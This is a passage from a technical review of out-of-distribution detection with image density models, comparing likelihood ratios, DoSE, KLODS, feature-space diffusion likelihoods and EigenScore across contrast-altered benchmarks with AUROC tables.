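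Re-encoding the images would let researchers measure the two effects separately. They could apply a power curve to all images, retrain the flow and compare the new likelihoods with the old ones. If both models were perfect, each log-likelihood would change by exactly the logarithm of the curve's Jacobian determinant. Any further change in the ranking of out-of-distribution images would come from estimation error in at least one of the two models.

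The two kinds of PixelCNN++ fit clothing almost equally well but rank digits in opposite ways, so at least one of them estimates the density of digits incorrectly. Comparing many architectures with equal likelihoods on familiar images would show how far the likelihoods of unfamiliar images depend on the choice of model. If every good model ranked house numbers above photographs, estimation error would become a less convincing explanation, although the models could still share the same bias.

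Contrast-matched images can test whether the information needed to tell two datasets apart is missing from the model or only from its likelihood. In the Glow model trained on CelebA, it was missing only from the likelihood, because the length of the latent vector still separated faces from contrast-matched house numbers.

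## Detectors that add a second measurement to the likelihood

If a contrast change gives foreign and familiar images the same likelihoods, a detector that uses only the likelihood can't tell them apart. A detector with a second measurement can still work unless the change also matches that measurement. The complexity-corrected score S subtracts the size of the compressed image, which is measured without the model. Other methods train a second density model or take more measurements from the flow.

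### Comparing two density models

A black background is easy to predict, so an image with a lot of black gets a high likelihood whether it shows a digit or a shoe. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to remove this effect by training two autoregressive models. The first learns from ordinary training images. The second, called the background model, learns from damaged copies, in which each pixel value has probability μ of being replaced by a random integer from 0 to 255. Setting μ = 0.1 would replace about 78 of the 784 values in a picture of clothing. The damage should harm shapes more than plain background, so the second model should learn mainly the background.

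The detector scores an image by the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

Here p₀ is the background model, and a low score suggests a foreign image. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains the formula by splitting each log-likelihood into a background part and a foreground part. If both models give the background the same likelihood, the background parts cancel and only the foreground affects the score.

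That condition is hard to guarantee. Serrà and colleagues object that both models must capture the background equally well, and that the user has to choose two settings, μ and the strength of a penalty on the background model's weights. Scoring an image also takes about twice as long.

Against contrast changes, a ratio has an advantage that follows from splitting the average likelihood into entropy and KL divergence. If q is the distribution of foreign images, the average of LLR over q is

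KL(q‖p₀) − KL(q‖p)

The entropy of q contributes equally to both log-likelihoods, so it cancels in the ratio. By the log₂ k rule, doubling an image's contrast lowers its log-likelihood under either model by about one bit per dimension, and the subtraction removes this shared drop. The ratio still changes if the edit changes the two KL terms by different amounts. S has roughly the same property, because the compressor acts as the second model. Zhang and colleagues left Ren and colleagues' ratio out of their experiments, partly because it had no published results on flows, so their results don't show how well it works on matched images.

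The choice of second model matters a great deal. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, replaced the damaged copies with 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of small photographs. They started from a Glow trained on the familiar images and subtracted the log-likelihood given by one of three second models. These are the AUROCs for single images:

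| Familiar and foreign sets | Glow alone | Minus PNG | Minus Glow trained on Tiny Images | Minus PixelCNN++ trained on Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 8.8% | 75.4% | 93.9% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 57.3% | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 98.3% | 74.4% | 100% | 100% |

When the first model is a Glow, subtracting the likelihood of a second Glow works far better on SVHN than subtracting that of a PixelCNN++. PixelCNN++ fits the CIFAR photographs much better than Glow does, but its advantage on SVHN's house numbers is smaller, so subtracting its likelihood lowers the scores of the CIFAR photographs most. With PixelCNN++ as both models, the AUROC on SVHN is 94.4%, similar to the 93.1% that Ren and colleagues had reported with damaged copies.

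In the last row, the likelihood already worked on its own, and subtracting the PNG size made detection worse. Zhang and colleagues also object that Tiny Images contains almost all the classes later used as foreign images. In their view, a detector trained with it isn't comparable with one trained only on familiar images.

### The last scale of a flow

Glow sets aside part of its latent vector at each of three stages, or scales. Schirrmeister and colleagues score an image with the contribution of the last one. Let h₀ be the image, h₁ and h₂ the numbers that the first two stages pass on, and z₁, z₂ and z₃ the parts of the latent vector. Stage i turns hᵢ₋₁ into yᵢ, which consists of hᵢ and zᵢ (at the last stage, only z₃). It adds

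cᵢ(x) = log p(zᵢ) + log |det dyᵢ/dhᵢ₋₁|

to the log-likelihood, and the three contributions add up to log p(x). The last-scale score is c₃, and a low value counts as suspicious. It needs no second model and no further training.

The first two stages are discarded because they mostly measure fine detail that all photographs share. Full likelihoods from Glow models trained on different datasets rank images almost identically, with a mean correlation of 0.99. The mean correlation for c₃ is only 0.26, so the last stage depends much more on the training set.

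In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues encoded a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number, swapped their z₃ parts and decoded the results. Each decoded image showed the object whose z₃ it had received. They also held z₃ fixed and adjusted the other two parts to maximize the likelihood, which blurred the fine detail but kept the overall shape. On SVHN, the first stage's contribution has an AUROC of 7.0%, the second's 13.5% and the last's 92.9%.

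A test with Fourier transforms shows why contrast strongly affects the full likelihood. The transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The result looked like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood correlated above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and less than 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases. Changing the contrast by a factor k scales an image around its own mean, which multiplies the amplitude of every wave by k and leaves the phases unchanged, so the likelihood can change greatly while the image stays recognisable.

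The emphasis on local detail depends partly on the network's design. A Glow model with fully connected layers, which don't favour neighbouring pixels, fitted FashionMNIST much worse than a convolutional one (4.8 bits per dimension compared with 2.9). But its likelihood detected MNIST digits with an AUROC of 81%, compared with 15% for the convolutional model.

The last-scale score gives good results on SVHN, but it may miss photographs with reduced contrast. If the parts of the latent vector are independent under the model, c₃ is the model's log-density for h₂, a coarse summary of the image made up of 768 numbers. The detector still flags only low densities, so it can fail on h₂ as the original detector does on pixels. Fading a photograph should also make its coarse shapes fainter, which may move h₂ to a region of higher density.

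Zhang and colleagues raise a different objection, that c₃ isn't a proper likelihood for foreign images because the latent parts of those images may not be independent. They add that its logarithm is sometimes positive, but this isn't a fault by itself, since a density can exceed 1.

### Checking several statistics at once

A detector can check several numbers instead of choosing one. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) point out in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian has an ordinary first coordinate, but a length and a largest coordinate that random draws almost never have.

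Their method, DoSE, works with any trained density model:

1. Compute several statistics for every training image, such as the log-likelihood and its components.
2. For each statistic, fit a smooth curve that shows how common each value is among the training images.
3. For a new image, look up how common each of its values is and add the logarithms.
4. Flag the image if the total is below a threshold, which the user sets on held-out familiar images.

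The curves are kernel density estimates, made by placing a small bump at each training value and averaging the bumps. DoSE takes its name from the density of states in statistical physics, which counts how many configurations of a system share a value of some quantity. If the log-likelihood were its only statistic, DoSE would flag unusually high values as well as low ones, like a typicality test for single images. A second version passes all the statistics to a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training points. This version can detect an unusual combination of values that are each common on their own.

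Morningstar and colleagues support the method with an inequality. Suppose a density q assigns scores to familiar images with distribution p*. The probability that −log q(x) differs from the entropy of p* by at least ε is at most

(KL(p*‖q)² + variance of log q(x)) / ε²

A good q should therefore fit the familiar data and give them similar log-densities. Maximum-likelihood training optimizes only the fit. The researchers couldn't distinguish between the bound's values for several statistics, so they combined the statistics instead of choosing one. The bound also applies only to familiar images, so a small value doesn't guarantee that foreign images will stand out.

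DoSE can still fail if a single edit makes all its statistics match those of in-distribution images, because the proof for matched likelihoods also applies to several statistics at once. Adding statistics helps only if at least one of them, or some combination of them, still differs after the edit.

### Correlations between latent numbers

The Gaussian latent density depends only on a vector's length, so it can't be used to tell whether the coordinates of the latents of out-of-distribution images tend to rise and fall together.

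In a two-pixel example, a flow with a constant volume term maps familiar images to two independent latent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. After a contrast change, foreign images map to latent numbers with the same mean and variance but a correlation of 0.9. The average of −log p(z) depends only on the means and variances, so it is log 2π + 1, or 2.84 nats, for both sets.

The foreign points lie along a diagonal, however. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same latent density, but the foreign source produces points near the first about 13,000 times as often as points near the second. Given a batch of points, a detector can measure this with the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ. KLODS, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the score

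½(−log |Σ| + Tr Σ + μᵀμ − n)

where n is the number of latent coordinates and |Σ| is the determinant. For the familiar pairs, |Σ| is 1 and the trace is 2, so the score is 0. For the foreign pairs, the trace is still 2, but the determinant is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The score is −½ log 0.19, or 0.83 nats.

| Two latent numbers with mean 0 | Average of −log p(z) | KLODS score |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 1, independent (familiar) | 2.84 | 0 |
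| Variance 1, correlation 0.9 | 2.84 | 0.83 |
| Variance 0.25, independent | 2.09 | 0.64 |
| Variance 4, independent | 5.84 | 1.61 |

A low-likelihood threshold would flag only the last row. A typicality test would also flag the third row, and KLODS flags all three out-of-distribution datasets. The determinant term in the KLODS score raises it when the latents bunch together, and the trace term raises it when they spread out.

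The formula is the KL divergence of a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ from the standard Gaussian, to which the flow should map familiar images. It equals the average of −log p(z) over the batch minus the entropy of the fitted Gaussian. KLODS therefore uses the entropy of the incoming data, which the typicality test leaves out. In the two-pixel example, the correlation lowers the entropy of the foreign pairs by 0.83 nats, and this difference accounts for the whole score.

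### Why foreign latents should differ

Zhang and colleagues derive the method from the fact that an invertible function doesn't change the KL divergence between two distributions. If house numbers are far from photographs in pixel space, their latents are equally far from the photographs' latents. Training brings the photographs' latents close to the standard Gaussian, so the house numbers' latents should be far from it.

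The last step isn't automatic, because KL divergence has no triangle inequality and depends on the order of its arguments. The researchers therefore prove approximate versions for Gaussians. If KL(N₁‖N₂) is at most ε₁ and KL(N₂‖N₃) is at most ε₂, and both are small, then KL(N₁‖N₃) is less than about

3ε₁ + 3ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂)

They also prove that when the divergence between two Gaussians is small in one direction, it is about equally small in the other. Neither bound depends on the number of dimensions, so both can apply to flows.

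These results apply only to Gaussian latents. In a normality test on 2,000 images per dataset, familiar latents always passed. The researchers report that foreign latents with smaller or similar variance also passed, except for constant images under the SVHN model. Their table shows at least two more exceptions: small ImageNet photographs under the CIFAR-10 model, and low-contrast versions of those photographs under the SVHN model.

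For latents that aren't Gaussian, the score is a lower bound on the true divergence, because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance and so the smallest divergence from the standard Gaussian. A high score is therefore still good evidence that a batch is foreign, but a low score is weaker evidence that it is familiar, since a distribution can have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations and still be far from Gaussian. The theory predicts a large divergence for foreign images but doesn't guarantee that it will show up in their means and covariances.

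In one experiment, researchers encoded NotMNIST letters with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and computed the mean and covariance of their latent vectors. They then drew new latent vectors from a Gaussian with that mean and covariance and decoded them. The decoded images were blurred letters, although the model was trained only on photographs. The same procedure also produced digits, house numbers and faces.

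### Scoring a single image

One latent vector has no covariance, and a handful aren't enough for a vector with thousands of coordinates. KLODS solves this problem by cutting the latent vector into pieces and treating the pieces as separate samples:

1. Encode each of the m images and normalize the latents to mean 0 and variance 1 under the model's latent distribution.
2. Keep only the last scale, a block of 4×4 positions and 48 channels.
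3. Cut the block into 48 vectors, one per channel, each with 16 numbers.
4. Pool the 48m vectors and compute their mean μ and covariance Σ.
5. Compute the score with n = 16 and flag the batch if it exceeds a threshold.

Cutting the block by channel keeps neighbouring positions in the same vector. The researchers found that foreign latents are correlated mainly between neighbouring positions, with a similar pattern in almost every channel, so the pooled vectors preserve the correlation. Cutting by position would instead keep the correlations between channels, which showed no common pattern. Without cutting, the covariance matrix would be 768×768, and its determinant would be zero for batches of up to 768 images unless the program added a correction.

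Even when an image's 768 latent numbers are cut into 48 vectors of 16, those vectors are few for estimating the 136 distinct entries of a 16×16 covariance matrix. If the latent numbers of a familiar image were independent, its expected score would still be about 1.8 nats instead of 0, because small samples contain chance correlations. For a batch of five, the expected score would be about 0.3. A threshold can allow for this offset but not for the random variation around it, which helps explain why KLODS works better on batches.

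### Results before and after a contrast change

Zhang and colleagues compared KLODS on single images with S, the last-scale score and the support-vector version of DoSE. The table covers the 13 pairs with results at both the original and the adjusted contrast. Each cell gives the AUROC in percent before and after the contrast adjustment. LSUN is a collection of scenes such as bedrooms and classrooms.

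| Glow trained on | Foreign set and factor | S | Last scale | DoSE | KLODS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CelebA, 0.08 | 83.1 → 81.4 | 100 → 41.6 | 100 → 48.0 | 100 → 82.2 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10, 0.12 | 43.8 → 75.3 | 97.7 → 47.7 | 96.2 → 50.5 | 98.9 → 72.5 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100, 0.12 | 44.9 → 75.2 | 97.3 → 48.6 | 96.5 → 54.5 | 98.8 → 75.3 |
| SVHN | ImageNet, 0.07 | 78.7 → 99.6 | 99.8 → 42.2 | 99.9 → 55.7 | 99.9 → 84.0 |
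| SVHN | LSUN, 0.06 | 91.8 → 81.3 | 100 → 3.0 | 91.6 → 69.5 | 100 → 91.6 |
| SVHN | Random pixels, 0.008 | 100 → 97.9 | 100 → 0.0 | 100 → 96.8 | 100 → 98.6 |
| CelebA | SVHN, 1.8 | 83.9 → 90.5 | 99.3 → 99.9 | 99.7 → 85.2 | 94.7 → 98.9 |
| CelebA | ImageNet, 0.2 | 16.5 → 88.5 | 99.7 → 97.9 | 99.8 → 91.0 | 100 → 93.3 |
| CelebA | Random pixels, 0.012 | 91.0 → 97.2 | 100 → 98.1 | 100 → 90.9 | 100 → 99.5 |
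| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, 2.0 | 95.0 → 94.0 | 92.9 → 98.9 | 95.5 → 93.7 | 82.6 → 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA, 0.3 | 86.3 → 95.0 | 96.6 → 7.8 | 99.5 → 46.5 | 85.2 → 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, 0.3 | 91.1 → 96.4 | 82.8 → 94.8 | 98.0 → 61.2 | 98.9 → 83.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels, 0.02 | 100 → 98.8 | 100 → 1.9 | 100 → 64.7 | 100 → 99.7 |
| Average of the 13 pairs | | 77.4 → 90.1 | 97.4 → 52.5 | 98.2 → 69.9 | 96.8 → 87.6 |

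After the contrast change, S never falls below 75% on any of the 13 pairs, although the last-scale score falls below 60% on eight and DoSE on five. DoSE still has an AUROC of 93.7% on house numbers at double contrast, the example that Zhang and colleagues use to introduce the manipulation. The claim that matching could make all likelihood-based methods fail is therefore too strong. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues claimed only that more complicated methods "can also be affected", which fits the results better.

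S also fails on five sets, but all of them are unaltered. They are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under the SVHN model, and the same two sets plus small ImageNet photographs under the CelebA model. These photographs tend to be more complex than the training images, so subtracting their large compressed size makes them look familiar.

S works well on the matched sets because it detects a difference in compressed file size. Matching makes the sum of entropy and KL divergence equal for the familiar and foreign sets, so if the foreign set has the larger divergence, its entropy must be lower. Images with lower entropy usually compress to smaller files. KLODS uses a similar difference in the latent space.

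DoSE and the last-scale score degrade most under the SVHN model. Zhang and colleagues report that, under this model, the faded images overlap with the house numbers in full likelihood, latent term and last-scale likelihood. The model's last stage stretches every image of a dataset by about the same amount, so the last-scale likelihood closely follows the latent term and DoSE gains little from using both. Under the CelebA model, both detectors stay above 85% on all three adjusted sets. The two models differed in the same way in the annulus test.

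The lowest last-scale results come from ranking foreign images above familiar ones, as happened with the original likelihood detector. Under the CIFAR-10 model, a faded face gets a higher last-scale likelihood than a familiar photograph about 92% of the time. Constant images, which aren't in the table, give AUROCs of 0.4% under the SVHN model and 1.4% under the CIFAR-10 model. Flagging high values as well as low ones could catch many of these images, but it would help little with the four SVHN pairs with AUROCs between 41% and 49%, where familiar and foreign values probably overlap.

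### Which detector comes first

The full results cover 35 pairs, including the 13 adjusted ones. The printed summary counts results below 60% as notable failures and lists five for S, five for the last-scale score, six for DoSE and one for KLODS. The count for the last-scale score should be ten, since the figures above the summary include eight such results on adjusted sets and two on constant images. The other counts are correct.

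KLODS has the highest average over all 35 pairs, 90.7%, followed by DoSE with 85.5%, S with 82.7% and the last-scale score with 73.7%. But it comes second on both kinds of set, behind DoSE on the 22 unaltered sets (92.5% against 94.8%) and behind S on the 13 adjusted sets. A benchmark with fewer adjusted sets could therefore put DoSE first. KLODS is more consistent across the two kinds, which matters to a user who doesn't know what contrast the incoming images will have.

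Some of the changes in the table may come from differences between implementations, because Zhang and colleagues ran the three competing methods themselves only on pairs that the original papers hadn't reported. For S, the 86.3% for unaltered faces matches Serrà and colleagues' own result, which used a modified Glow and CIFAR-10 training images as the familiar set. The 95.0% for faded faces comes from the new implementation, which generally performed worse, so the apparent improvement doesn't isolate the effect of fading on S.

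DoSE has a similar problem. It scored below 75% when Zhang and colleagues ran it on the CelebA model with unaltered CIFAR photographs, but their main table gives the published figures of about 95%. Part of DoSE's fall from 99.5% to 46.5% on faded faces could therefore come from a difference between implementations. KLODS doesn't have this problem, because both of its figures come from the same implementation.

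### How many images KLODS needs

KLODS improves quickly on most pairs when several images come from the same source:

| Glow trained on | Foreign set | 1 image | 2 images | 5 images | 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, factor 2.0 | 95.0% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10, factor 0.12 | 72.5% | 77.2% | 97.0% | 99.3% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10, unaltered | 69.0% | 86.3% | 99.6% | 100% |
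| CIFAR-10 | CelebA, factor 0.3 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 84.3% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, factor 0.3 | – | 68.2% | 72.0% | 74.3% |

With batches of five, its average AUROC over all the pairs tested is 98.1%, compared with 64.6% for the typicality test and 80.3% for the annulus test. The result for faded faces in batches of ten is uncertain, because a separate table gives 100% instead of 94.5%.

In the last row of the table, KLODS scored only 73.1% on batches of ten faded ImageNet photographs. Two versions that don't cut up the latent vector did better, scoring 94.8% with the last scale and 98.4% with the full vector. Zhang and colleagues attribute KLODS's poor result to weak correlations between neighbouring latents at low contrast. They call this the only exception to the advantage of cutting, but the same table contains another. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, KLODS scored 94.7% and the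 uncut last scale 99.3%.

Averaged over that comparison, KLODS scored 98.95% in batches of ten, while the uncut last scale scored 99.63% and the full latent vector scored 98.75%. The typicality test scored 64.4%. Nearly all of the improvement over the typicality test therefore comes from measuring the covariance. Cutting is useful mainly because it lets the method score a single image.

CIFAR-100 remains difficult to detect with the CIFAR-10 model. KLODS reaches 54.1% on single images and about 70% on batches of 200, while the typicality test reaches 72.4% at the same batch size. The researchers attribute this to the similarity of the two datasets and the quality of the model, which doesn't generate recognisable CIFAR-10 images. If the latents of CIFAR-10 images are themselves far from a standard Gaussian, their scores rise and the gap to out-of-distribution images narrows. A flow that generates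 better samples should then detect CIFAR-100 better, but the researchers didn't test this.

The theory also doesn't cover VAEs, because they aren't invertible, or autoregressive models, because they have no latent vector of this kind. The researchers still applied the uncut method to VAEs. On CIFAR-100 in batches of 150, it scored 98.0%, compared with 88.4% for the typicality test. But on small ImageNet photographs in batches of 25, it scored 54.0%, close to guessing, while the typicality test scored 99.8%. Replacing the likelihood with the covariance can therefore lose information that the likelihood contained.

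### Attacks on the second measurement

KLODS also withstood the rescaling of latent vectors, which gave the annulus test an AUROC of 0%. It performed as well as before on groups of images, except that dataset pairs involving CIFAR-10 needed about five more images per batch. Rescaling doesn't change a latent vector's direction, so most of the correlation between neighbours remains.

Zhang and colleagues didn't design either manipulation to defeat KLODS, however. An attacker who knew that a service used KLODS could search for the factor that gives the lowest KLODS score, using only the detector's scores. The AUROC for faces under the CIFAR-10 model had already fallen from 85.2% to 64.9% at a factor chosen for another purpose, and a different factor might lower it further. Adding a little noise or blur might also change the correlations between neighbouring latents.

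An attacker with access to the decoder could construct latent vectors with any chosen distribution. The researchers argue that even this wouldn't necessarily defeat KLODS, because the attacker would have to remove the correlations that reveal the images as out-of-distribution while keeping the images recognisable. The researchers' experiment with NotMNIST suggests that this could be difficult, because the same correlations helped to produce recognisable letters.

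## Detectors that use learned features, diffusion models or deliberate noise

DoSE and KLODS take their extra measurements from the flow itself, but several detectors from 2025 and 2026 add an encoder, a network already trained on a large image collection. The encoder turns an image into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features, which mostly describe what the picture shows. A detector can fit a density model to the features of familiar images and flag new images whose features have a low density under that model.

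Contrast should affect a likelihood computed from learned features less. In pixel space, the log₂ k rule holds because stretching the pixel values spreads the same images over a larger volume. Stretching the pixel values doesn't automatically spread out the features in the same way. If an encoder computes the same features for a photograph and its faded copy, both get the same likelihood. Training encourages this, because a classifier has to give both copies the same label. Li and colleagues add that network architectures and data augmentation are designed to keep predictions stable under such changes. But no encoder ignores contrast or noise completely, and when the features do change, the factor k alone isn't enough to predict whether the likelihood will rise or fall.

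### From a denoiser to a likelihood

The recent studies mostly use diffusion models to estimate density. A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise. During training, a program adds noise to each example at a random level t, from almost none at t = 0 to almost pure noise at t = 1, and the network learns to predict the clean version. If the noise has variance σ², the best possible prediction from a noisy input y is

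D(y) = y + σ² ∇log pₜ(y)

Here pₜ is the density of the training data after the noise is added. A good denoiser therefore also gives the slope of the log-density at every noise level.

Sampling from a diffusion model usually involves random steps, which don't give a likelihood directly. The probability-flow equation replaces them with a deterministic path that has the same distribution at every noise level:

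dz/dt = f(z, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇log pₜ(z)

The functions f and g describe how the noising process shrinks the data and adds noise. To score a point z, a numerical solver follows the equation from t = 0 to t = 1, where the data have become practically Gaussian. The path is reversible, so the change-of-variables formula applies:

log p₀(z(0)) = log p₁(z(1)) + ∫ (divergence of the motion) dt

The divergence is the rate at which the motion expands a tiny region around the point. Its integral plays the same role as the volume term of a normalizing flow. For example, suppose a single feature follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation ½. The motion doubles each value, so the final values have standard deviation 1 and the integral is log 2.

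Calculating the divergence exactly is slow when there are many coordinates, so programs estimate it by multiplying the matrix of derivatives by a random vector and taking the dot product of the result with the same vector. This estimate is correct on average. The resulting likelihood, which papers often call exact, is exact only for the learned denoiser, and only up to the errors of the solver and the divergence estimate.

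### Likelihoods in representation space

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, argue that likelihood "is not inherently flawed" and attribute its failures to pixel space. They first trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels, and it gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10, as Glow does. The likelihoods from a second diffusion model, trained on features from a ResNet-18 CIFAR-10 classifier, separated the two datasets much better.

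Their main test used ImageNet-1K, with its 1,000 classes, as the familiar set and four foreign sets: OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. They compared the diffusion likelihood with two simpler scores computed from the same features. The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to similar training images. The residual score measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions in which familiar features vary. These are the average AUROCs:

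| Encoder | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, trained without labels | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| DINO, trained without labels | 87.2% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 93.2% | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| ViT, trained with labels | 95.2% | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| ResNet-50d, trained with labels | 83.2% | 89.7% | 86.7% |

Among the encoders trained without labels, replacing MAE with DINOv2 raises the AUROC of the diffusion likelihood by 29 points. With any one of these encoders, the three scores differ by less than 3 points, so performance depends mostly on the encoder. The diffusion likelihood clearly outperforms the two simpler scores with ViT but does worse than both with ResNet-50d. The two encoders trained with labels were also trained on ImageNet-21K, which is much broader than the in-distribution dataset and may include some of the out-of-distribution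 subjects.

Ding and colleagues found a similar result with medical images, treating tissue without tumours as familiar and tissue with tumours as foreign. The diffusion likelihood reached 89.4% with an encoder trained on tissue images, but only 61.3% with DINO, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs.

Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models of varying quality on DINOv2 features, and the models that fitted familiar images better were also better at detecting unfamiliar ones. This goes against the earlier finding that better density estimation can harm detection, so the conflict between fit and detection seems to depend on the space in which one measures density.

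Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the same idea with weaker encoders. They fitted a diffusion model to the features of ResNet-18 classifiers from the OpenOOD benchmark, each trained on the familiar dataset. The table gives the AUROC first for foreign sets that resemble the familiar one, then for more distant sets. The latent term is log p₁(z(1)) without the integral.

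| Familiar set | Diffusion likelihood | Latent term only | Nearest neighbours | One Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3%, 91.7% | 89.4%, 92.5% | 90.6%, 93.0% | 69.2%, 75.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2%, 79.4% | 75.9%, 78.1% | 80.2%, 82.4% | 70.5%, 67.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | 52.2%, 63.8% | 59.1%, 71.1% | 81.6%, 93.2% | 70.9%, 77.2% |

For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the diffusion likelihood reached 93.3%, while Choi and colleagues' pixel-level Glow scored 7.5%. Most of this improvement again seems to come from the encoder, because nearest neighbours reached 92.7% with the same features. On ImageNet-200, the diffusion likelihood was close to guessing for foreign datasets that resemble the training images. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small for 200 classes. Even a single Gaussian on the same features detected foreign images better, so the features did contain useful information.

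Järve and colleagues also prove that a density threshold gives the best possible AUROC if foreign inputs are spread uniformly over the space. This is because only p affects the ranking by q/p when q is constant. Whether foreign inputs are uniform depends on the encoding, so the theorem is compatible with Le Lan and Dinh's argument. Nobody has shown that real foreign images are uniform in any encoder's feature space.

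Neither study tested images with altered contrast or other corruptions. Their AUROCs therefore can't settle whether features resist the edits that defeat pixel likelihoods.

### How corruptions move the features

Bhuyan (2026) tested detectors directly on corrupted images in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Bhuyan trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 features from three encoders and measured how far blur and noise lowered the average log-likelihood of familiar images. The last three columns give AUROCs for foreign sets, counting the corrupted photographs of CIFAR-10-C as foreign. All figures use features rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

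| Encoder | Fall in log-likelihood | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 81 | 85.9% | 96.3% | 56.8% |
| CLIP | 282 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 4,171 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 98.1% |

With DINOv2, the detector barely distinguishes corrupted photographs from clean ones. This makes it poor at monitoring image quality but suits full-spectrum evaluation, which requires a detector to treat the two alike. ResNet-50 features have the opposite strengths and are the worst of the three for finding new classes. Using features instead of pixels therefore doesn't make a likelihood robust by itself, because the result depends on which image changes the encoder learned to ignore. A single AUROC for all of CIFAR-10-C also combines contrast changes with noise, the corruption that pixel-level models detected most easily.

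Bhuyan converts each encoder's log-likelihood into a p-value, the share of familiar images that score at least as low, and flags an image if its smallest p-value is below a threshold. This combination of encoders reaches at least 94% on SVHN, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10-C and a set of textures. Bhuyan also proves that, at any given threshold, the combination catches at least as many foreign images as the best single encoder. But checking three p-values produces more false alarms. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% with three independent encoders, each would need a threshold of about 1.7%, so the combination can still miss images that the best encoder would catch alone at that rate. The combination is also designed to flag corrupted photographs of familiar classes.

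Other studies find that corruption disturbs learned features even when a detector is supposed to accept corrupted images. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested detectors based on CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. Their AUROCs were more than 20% lower when the familiar images came from ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet, instead of clean ImageNet.

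*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) compared 40 detectors on images with visible artefacts of varying colour, such as ink marks on medical images. Detectors based on features lost more performance as the colour varied than detectors based on a classifier's confidence. Some of the main directions of variation in the features followed colour, and removing those directions reduced this loss for several methods. A similar correction might help with contrast, but the experiment concerned artefact colour.

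Published averages can hide such differences. *TASTE* (2026), a detector that takes a classifier's task into account, gives substantially different results across its 19 test corruptions, which include contrast.

### EigenScore and the uncertainty of a denoiser

A diffusion model can also detect foreign images without an encoder or a likelihood. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one on the pixels of familiar images and measures the model's uncertainty about a noisy input.

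Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The denoiser returns their average, and a covariance matrix describes how they spread around it. For noise of variance σ², that matrix is

Cov(x | y) = σ² · dD/dy

where dD/dy is the matrix of derivatives of the denoiser. Its largest eigenvalues are the variances in the directions of greatest uncertainty. EigenScore treats large values as suspicious, on the assumption that a denoiser is less certain about images unlike its training data.

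Computing the full matrix would be expensive, so the method estimates only the three largest eigenvalues:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the test image.
2. Choose three random directions and move the noisy image slightly forward and backward along each one.
3. Denoise both versions and take the difference between the results as the new direction.
4. Make the three directions perpendicular and repeat until they settle on those with the largest response.
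5. Add up the three eigenvalues, and repeat the procedure with other noise samples and noise levels.
6. Standardize the result for each noise level using the training images, and add the results.

Over 12 dataset pairs drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, EigenScore averaged an AUROC of 86.9%. The diffusion likelihood on pixels reached 58.4%, and the best competing method, which measures how well a diffusion model reconstructs an image, reached 81.7%. EigenScore did much better than reconstruction when CIFAR-10 was paired with CIFAR-100 (88.4% compared with 61.8%), but worse when CIFAR-10 was paired with SVHN (82.5% compared with 94.4%).

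Those figures depend on information that a deployed detector wouldn't have. For each pair, Shoushtari and colleagues used 500 familiar and 500 foreign validation images to choose the noise levels and the way of combining samples. With the same settings for every pair, the average fell to 83.4%, which cut the lead over reconstruction from 5.2 points to 1.7. For CIFAR-100 and CelebA, the AUROC fell from 70.0% to 44.8%.

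The theory behind EigenScore also has a gap. Shoushtari and colleagues argue that a denoiser must make larger errors, on average, on foreign images than on familiar ones. Their proof compares two denoisers on the same images, however, whereas a detector compares one denoiser on two sets of images. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, correct this by writing the difference in average error between foreign and familiar images as

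(difference in how hard the images are to denoise) + (mismatch)

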